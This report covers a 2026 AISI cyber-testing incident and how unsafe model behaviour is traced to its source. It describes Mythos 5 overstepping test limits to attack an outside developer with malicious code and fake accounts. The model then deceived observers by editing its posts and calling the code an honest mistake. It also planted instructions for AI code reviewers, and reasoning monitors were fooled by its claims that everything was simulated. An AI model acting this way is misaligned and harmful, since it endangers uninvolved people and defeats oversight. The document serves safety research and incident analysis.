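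In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking AI agents to break into them and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran this challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. To see the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

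On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They found 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub and looked there for related projects, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It chose a project whose developer had nothing to do with the test, proposed a change that contained malicious code, and created fake identities to press the developer to accept it. When someone else warned publicly that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, called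 the problem an "honest mistake", and tried to add the code again. The developer never accepted it.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several attempts had narrowly failed because alert people, rather than any technical barrier, stopped them.

The 10 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A database could reasonably count this as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident, so totals from different databases can't be meaningfully compared unless the databases use the same counting rule.

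Part of the cause was a mistake in the test instructions, which in some runs prohibited agents from using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of its ten runs with the faulty instructions. But AISI also saw agents go out of bounds when their instructions were correct.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in the first three incidents the company disclosed, the models got online because of a partner's mistake, while AISI had connected Mythos 5 on purpose. Because the AISI case came from a different tester with a different setup, it made the model itself a more likely common cause. From Anthropic's cases alone, readers might have concluded that fixing the partner's network would solve the problem.

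Before publishing its first report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub what had happened. They removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users involved, and AISI contacted other affected parties. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

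### Two investigations of the same behaviour

AISI and Anthropic then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and both published on 23 October. They had agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine Mythos 5 runs with out-of-bounds actions, which matches AISI's figures. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic found further attempts of the same kind in the eight runs besides the worst one. For example, Mythos 5 published a fake payment page to spread malware, and in five runs it tried to plant instructions for AI tools that review code.

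*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's main experiment, which replayed the incident in a simulation. During a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

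Yet when asked directly, after about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. While working on the task, it tended to argue, often badly, that the developer was simulated. For instance, it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file.

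Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks. They could read the model's full reasoning but had no detailed information about its training, so they couldn't test that explanation.

When Anthropic investigated its own four incidents in September, it examined its released models and their training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. This is discouraging for tracing, because Anthropic had the weights, the training data and the people who did the training, which is more than an outside investigator would have had even with a perfect AIBOM. Anthropic did find that adding more alignment training, meant to make a model act as intended, reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

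AISI also tested whether other models would do the same thing. It ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
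| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A warning sent only to Anthropic would therefore have missed the second-worst model, GPT-6 Astra. AISI had tested it before its public release and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently on a real network.

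The two organisations disagree about why Anthropic's newer models did so much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI says the newer models may just have recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Anthropic's training result is some evidence for its view, but that result also comes from a test. A company that replaces Mythos 5 with a newer model will probably be safer, though neither investigation can show by how much.

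AISI published its methods, its edited summary and 15 kinds of bad argument it had found, with short excerpts that hide the developer's identity. Anthropic went further and released the transcript of one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious Python package to PyPI and 15 systems installed it. Outside researchers can read the transcript and check Anthropic's interpretation.

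### Liability and antitrust

When AISI disclosed the incident, The Record reported that this and similar cases had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. A company whose model breaks into someone's computers could be sued, and a frank incident report would help the plaintiff. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't prevent a lawsuit.

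American hospitals have a better arrangement. Since 2005, federal law has kept the analyses they send to patient safety organisations out of most court cases, while patients can still obtain their medical records and sue. A similar law for AI would protect a company's explanation of what went wrong but not its logs. Full immunity for anything a company reports would be a mistake, because the company could avoid paying for the harm by reporting it first.

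Antitrust law makes companies cautious about sharing information with competitors. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of model versions that fail on a certain prompt is similar technical information, and has little to do with prices or release dates. But dangerous medical advice from a model isn't a cybersecurity threat, so a cautious lawyer might think the statement doesn't cover sharing information about it. New guidance that includes safety flaws would probably be enough to fix this without a broad exemption, which companies could use to shield other agreements.

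### Confidentiality and access

AISI and Anthropic agreed on two levels of access to sensitive transcripts, a sensible arrangement because it lets investigators see everything without giving everyone involved the developer's name or a working attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is receiving the AISI transcripts for an independent review. For its own four incidents, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information.

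Outside reviewers don't always get such good terms. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an Anthropic document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if a company vetoed such a review, the public might never know it existed.

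Testing before release also depends on the developer's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Whatever the companies' reasons, a tester that has just published an incident embarrassing to a developer is in a weak position if it needs that developer's consent for its next test. A legal right to test the most capable models would remove that dependence.

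### Incidents that go unreported

Companies can report only the incidents they notice. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which dated from January 2026, until it was collecting material for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Few organisations keep records on that scale, and a hospital may keep none of its chatbot's conversations.

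Anthropic tested new automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because they also classed Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated as true. Monitors that check actions, such as an upload to a public site, are harder to fool this way.

Early reports can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased and regretted making such strong claims. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours will produce more mistakes of this kind, so the first report should be short and open to correction, with the analysis due later. The model's name and a description of what it did would be enough for other users to look for the same behaviour.

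The laws probably would not have required anyone to report the AISI incident. Mythos 5 deceived a software developer, not Anthropic, and nobody was hurt, so the case seems to fall outside California's definition, and the EU's rules generally require actual harm. AISI and Anthropic published it voluntarily. Anthropic says it will now publish incidents regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports and when, but it will write those criteria itself.

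Extending the legal reporting duties to near misses would cover such cases. Requiring reports of every near miss would overwhelm the authorities with reports of failed jailbreaks, so the duty should cover only cases where a model acted against real people or systems without permission, whether or not it succeeded. AISI's 10 runs and Anthropic's four incidents would all have met that test, and a regulator comparing the reports would have seen that both sets included Mythos 5.

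## Tracing an unsafe behaviour to its source, step by step

Three companies sell medical chatbots. When parents ask about a feverish toddler, each chatbot recommends an adult dose of paracetamol in about 1% of its answers. An investigator has reports about all three and wants to find the cause. The chatbots, models and numbers in this example are invented, but the steps would be the same in a real case.

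| Chatbot | Origin of its model | Recorded ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Built on I, a fine-tune of base model B on dataset D | I, D, B |
| 2 | Built on K, a further fine-tune of I | I, K, D, B |
| 3 | The company fine-tuned B on D itself | D, B |

### Checking for simpler causes

The investigator first reproduces the advice and saves the exact prompts, model versions and settings, then runs each model without the company's system prompt. If the bad advice stops, the system prompt probably caused it. Three companies could easily have copied the same one from a tutorial.

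Identical mistakes are also weaker evidence of shared ancestry than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

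The investigator should therefore put the same questions to several medical chatbots with different ancestors. If these chatbots also recommend adult doses, the mistake is probably common in the text that everyone trains on, and lineage records won't help much. In this example, they answer correctly.

### Comparing the ancestors

The ancestors that all three chatbots have in common are

{I, D, B} ∩ {I, K, D, B} ∩ {D, B} = {D, B}

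Chatbot 3 gives the bad advice but does not descend from I or K, so neither fine-tune can explain all three cases. They would become possible sources again if chatbot 3 turned out to have a separate fault.

D is the stronger suspect if few products use it. Suppose 40% of medical chatbots descend from B and 2% from D. Three chatbots picked at random would all descend from B 6.4% of the time, but from D only once in 125,000 draws.

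This comparison works only if the records are complete. To trace chatbot 2 back to D, the investigator needs three recorded links: chatbot 2 to K, K to I, and I to D. If publishers record each link 60% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that all three are on record is 0.6³, or about 22%. Finding D among the ancestors of all three chatbots requires five recorded links, and the probability of having them all is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Even 60% is optimistic for datasets, which most publishers don't declare in machine-readable form.

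A missing link can also point to the wrong suspect. If I's publisher had named B but not D, the three chatbots would have only B in common. The suspects therefore need testing before anyone sends a warning.

### Testing the base model and the dataset

The investigator tests base model B by itself, along with a model fine-tuned from B without dataset D, such as a medical model. The second model is useful because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training whatever the data, and because an unmodified base model may not answer questions the way a chatbot does.

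Each test needs enough runs to catch a rare failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs must be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 runs per model, or 598 in total.

| B alone | Descendant without D | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the advice | Gives the advice | B is the source |
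| Gives the advice | Doesn't | B is the source, and the descendant's training removed the fault |
| Doesn't | Gives the advice | The descendant has a fault of its own, or fine-tuning B brings the fault out |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | D is the source, perhaps only in combination with B |

If B's developer keeps its training data secret, B may have trained on D as well, so a failure by B wouldn't clear D.

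Suppose neither model gives the advice in 299 runs each. If B were the source and both models failed 1% of the time, two clean results would occur only 0.25% of the time. But the fault could be rarer in B than in the chatbots. At a rate of 0.1%, 299 runs would catch it only 26% of the time, and the investigator would need 2,995 runs for the same 95% chance.

Repeating one prompt also reveals little about other prompts, and parents will ask the question in thousands of ways. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, then tracks how the highest of these probabilities rises as more prompts are added. The paper uses that trend to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as it tested.

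Two clean tests point to D but don't prove that it is the cause. To confirm it, the investigator fine-tunes one copy of B on D and another on similar data with correct doses, using the same settings. If only the copy trained on D gives the bad advice, D is enough to cause the fault in B. The investigator should repeat both runs, since the same data has made a model misaligned in one run and not in another. Fine-tuning an unrelated base model on D would then show whether D is dangerous without B.

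### Listing everyone to warn

If D causes the fault in other base models too, the warning should go to everyone who trained on D and everyone who uses a model derived from theirs. The investigator can follow the records downstream to find these models, but will find a smaller share of them at each step. If 60% of links are on record, they would find about 60 of every 100 models trained directly on D, 36 of every 100 two links away, and 22 of every 100 three links away.

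Ancestry tests can find some of the rest, such as an undeclared model that descends from I. But they can't find a model that someone made by fine-tuning an unrelated base model on D, because it shares no weights with I or B. The site that hosts D should therefore put a notice on the dataset's page and contact any downloaders it can identify.

The warning should include the prompts and recommend at least 299 runs, so recipients can check their own products. B's developer should see the results too, but B's other users don't need a warning.

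### From the dataset to the responsible examples

D's owner also needs to know which examples to fix. Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a behaviour. The ideal method would retrain the model without each example in turn and measure how the behaviour changes, but this takes far too much compute for any sizeable dataset.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The influence of an example z on a behaviour φ is

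−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability that the model recommends the adult dose. Its gradient, ∇φ, is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases φ fastest. The model's error on the example z is ℓ(z), and training on z moves the weights to reduce it. The Hessian, H, describes how the total training error curves around the current weights, and its inverse adjusts for the fact that some changes to the weights increase that error much more than others. The score is high when training on z pushes the model towards the behaviour.

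A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. These approximations can be quite inaccurate. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2, retrained it 400 times on different parts of the data, and compared the actual changes in its behaviour with the changes four attribution methods had predicted. A perfect ranking would score 1.

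| Method | Correlation with retraining | What it needs besides the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | Control of the training run, to work backwards through every step |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | Several checkpoints saved during training |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | The final weights |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | The final weights |

MAGIC is by far the most accurate, but an outsider who has only a model's final weights can't use it on the original training. The investigator in the example can use it, because confirming the cause already involves fine-tuning B on D.

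Even a weak ranking can pick out groups of influential examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores cut the rate to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

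The scores are therefore informative, but a model trained without the worst fifth of the data is still badly misaligned. Deleting the faulty data may be enough if D contains a few wrong dosing tables, but the owner should withdraw the dataset if careless advice appears throughout it.

The most influential examples also differ between models. Paulo and colleagues found that for car advice, the scores from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for repeated runs of the same model. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. A list of bad examples computed for B may therefore miss the ones that most influence a different base model trained on D.

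### Matching text

A quicker approach is to search the training data for text from the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models. The Allen Institute for AI develops these models and publishes all their training data, which for the largest model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The system sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. When the model gives an answer, the system finds the longest passages in it that also appear word for word in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual of these, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by how closely they relate to the conversation. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes 4.46 seconds on a computer with 40 terabytes of fast storage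 and no graphics processors. Another AI model rated the relevance of the top document at an average of 1.82 on a scale of 0 to 3.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The search also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code was enough to break up longer matches and push the true source down the ranking.

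Text matching is a good first step in tracing the paracetamol advice because it is fast and might turn up a leaflet with a wrong dose. But it can't find the source of a fault that the model learned indirectly from its data, as when models trained on insecure code began to give violent advice.

### Flagging data by its effect inside the model

Some newer methods look at a model's internal activity, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used this activity to trace a real fault in OLMo 2 7B. During one stage of training, the model learned from about 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Afterwards, it complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

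The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a harmful answer and a refusal, and averaged this difference over 150 prompts. They then ranked training pairs by how closely the difference between the better and worse answers matched this average. In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the answer labelled better complied with a harmful request and the one labelled worse refused it.

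Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on the flagged pairs cut it by 78%. Ranking all the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for asking another AI model to judge every pair. The $30 excludes the work of preparing the 150 prompts.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every answer written by the four worst of the 20 AI models that generated the data. This was possible only because the dataset's makers had recorded which model wrote each answer.

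Fast methods of this kind work best when the bad examples resemble the bad behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simplest version scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. At those speeds, scoring a 50,000-example dataset would take 48 minutes with the simplest version and 16 hours with influence functions. The simplest version did well on bad medical advice. But when models became malicious after training on wrong answers to maths problems, it sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and influence functions were more reliable.

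Sometimes no special method is necessary. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, a classifier that checks text for signs of harm ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for influence functions. D's owner should start with a classifier or a pharmacist and use attribution for whatever they miss.

Investigators who blame someone for an unsafe behaviour should use more than one kind of attribution method and publish all the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could otherwise choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

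### How OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery

In practice, the cause isn't always a dataset or a parent model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly flattering.

OpenAI had trained the update partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the main one, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but together they may have caused the flattery.

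The update did well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could block a release. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

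This fixed the problem without establishing the exact cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the new signal, the equivalent of fine-tuning B without D. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery each change caused.

A more recent trace gave a clearer answer. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins for no good reason. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the company found that a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about them. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other personalities.

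OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But although the company had full access to its own records, *Where the goblins came from* notes that GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the new model had the same habit.

### How xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's account that an update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that they stayed in use for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot.

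To find the responsible lines, xAI removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed, a method called ablation. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines xAI identified. In them, Grok was told that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values and to echo hate speech from earlier posts in the same thread.

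An ablation gives better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-4o because it tests the suspected cause directly. Deleting a line of the instructions and rerunning the model takes minutes, whereas removing a reward signal requires retraining. An investigator should therefore test the instructions first.

xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, in a statement quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That goes too far. The instructions triggered the behaviour, but another model might have refused to post hate speech under the same instructions, and xAI's statement doesn't mention testing one.

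### Causes that no bill of materials lists

The minimum elements from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) would not have revealed the cause in any of these cases.

| Cause | Closest element | What the element asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from users' ratings (GPT-4o) | Model training properties | Training techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Balance between reward signals (GPT-4o) | Model training properties | Nothing on how developers weight the signals |
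| Reward for one personality (goblins) | Model training properties | Nothing on what the rewards favour |
| Old instructions (Grok) | System components | Models, databases and other software |

GPT-4o's training entry could have read "reinforcement learning from human feedback" both before and after the faulty update. OpenAI might have listed the users' ratings as a dataset, but a reader still couldn't have seen how much weight they had. The model and system timestamps would have helped a little, because they show when something changed, and in both the GPT-4o and Grok cases the bad behaviour began soon after an update.

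Two extra fields would help with future cases. The first would list the reward signals and their relative weights. Companies will probably resist publishing these weights, but they could at least keep them on file for investigators. The second would give a version number and hash for the system prompt, so customers could see when the prompt had changed even if the company kept the text secret.

The hash should cover everything the model receives. If xAI had hashed only the prompt it meant to use, the record would have looked normal even though other code was adding the old instructions. An AIBOM describes a product as its maker understands it, so investigators also need logs of what the product did.

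Datasets cause some of the faults that developers notice. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions that in 2025, Anthropic traced some of Claude's false statements to datasets containing fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. A list of training datasets would have included those datasets, but an outsider would still have needed to know which ones to suspect.

### Who can carry out each step

| Step | Open-weight model | Model available only through an API |
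|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | Anyone with the weights and the settings | Customers, while the provider still offers that version |
| Test the system prompt | The application builder | The application builder for its own prompt; the provider for any hidden instructions |
| Look up the ancestors | Anyone, as far as publishers recorded them | Mostly the provider |
| Test the base model and a descendant without D | Anyone with suitable computers | The provider, or customers if it offers both models |
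| Retrain without the suspect data | Anyone with the data and enough computing power | The provider |
| Find the responsible examples | Anyone with the data, though the most accurate method also needs control of the training | The provider |
| Warn everyone downstream | Publishers and model hubs, for the descendants they can find | The provider for its customers; application builders for theirs |

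Outsiders can do the first half of the investigation without permission if the model's weights are open. They usually can't trace the behaviour into the training data, which is rarely public. The OLMo models appear in so many attribution studies because they are among the few capable models with public data and checkpoints.

With an API-only model, the provider can investigate faster than anyone else, but outsiders can't check its explanation. Companies that build on such models should therefore save the model version, the date, the full prompt and the answer whenever something goes wrong.
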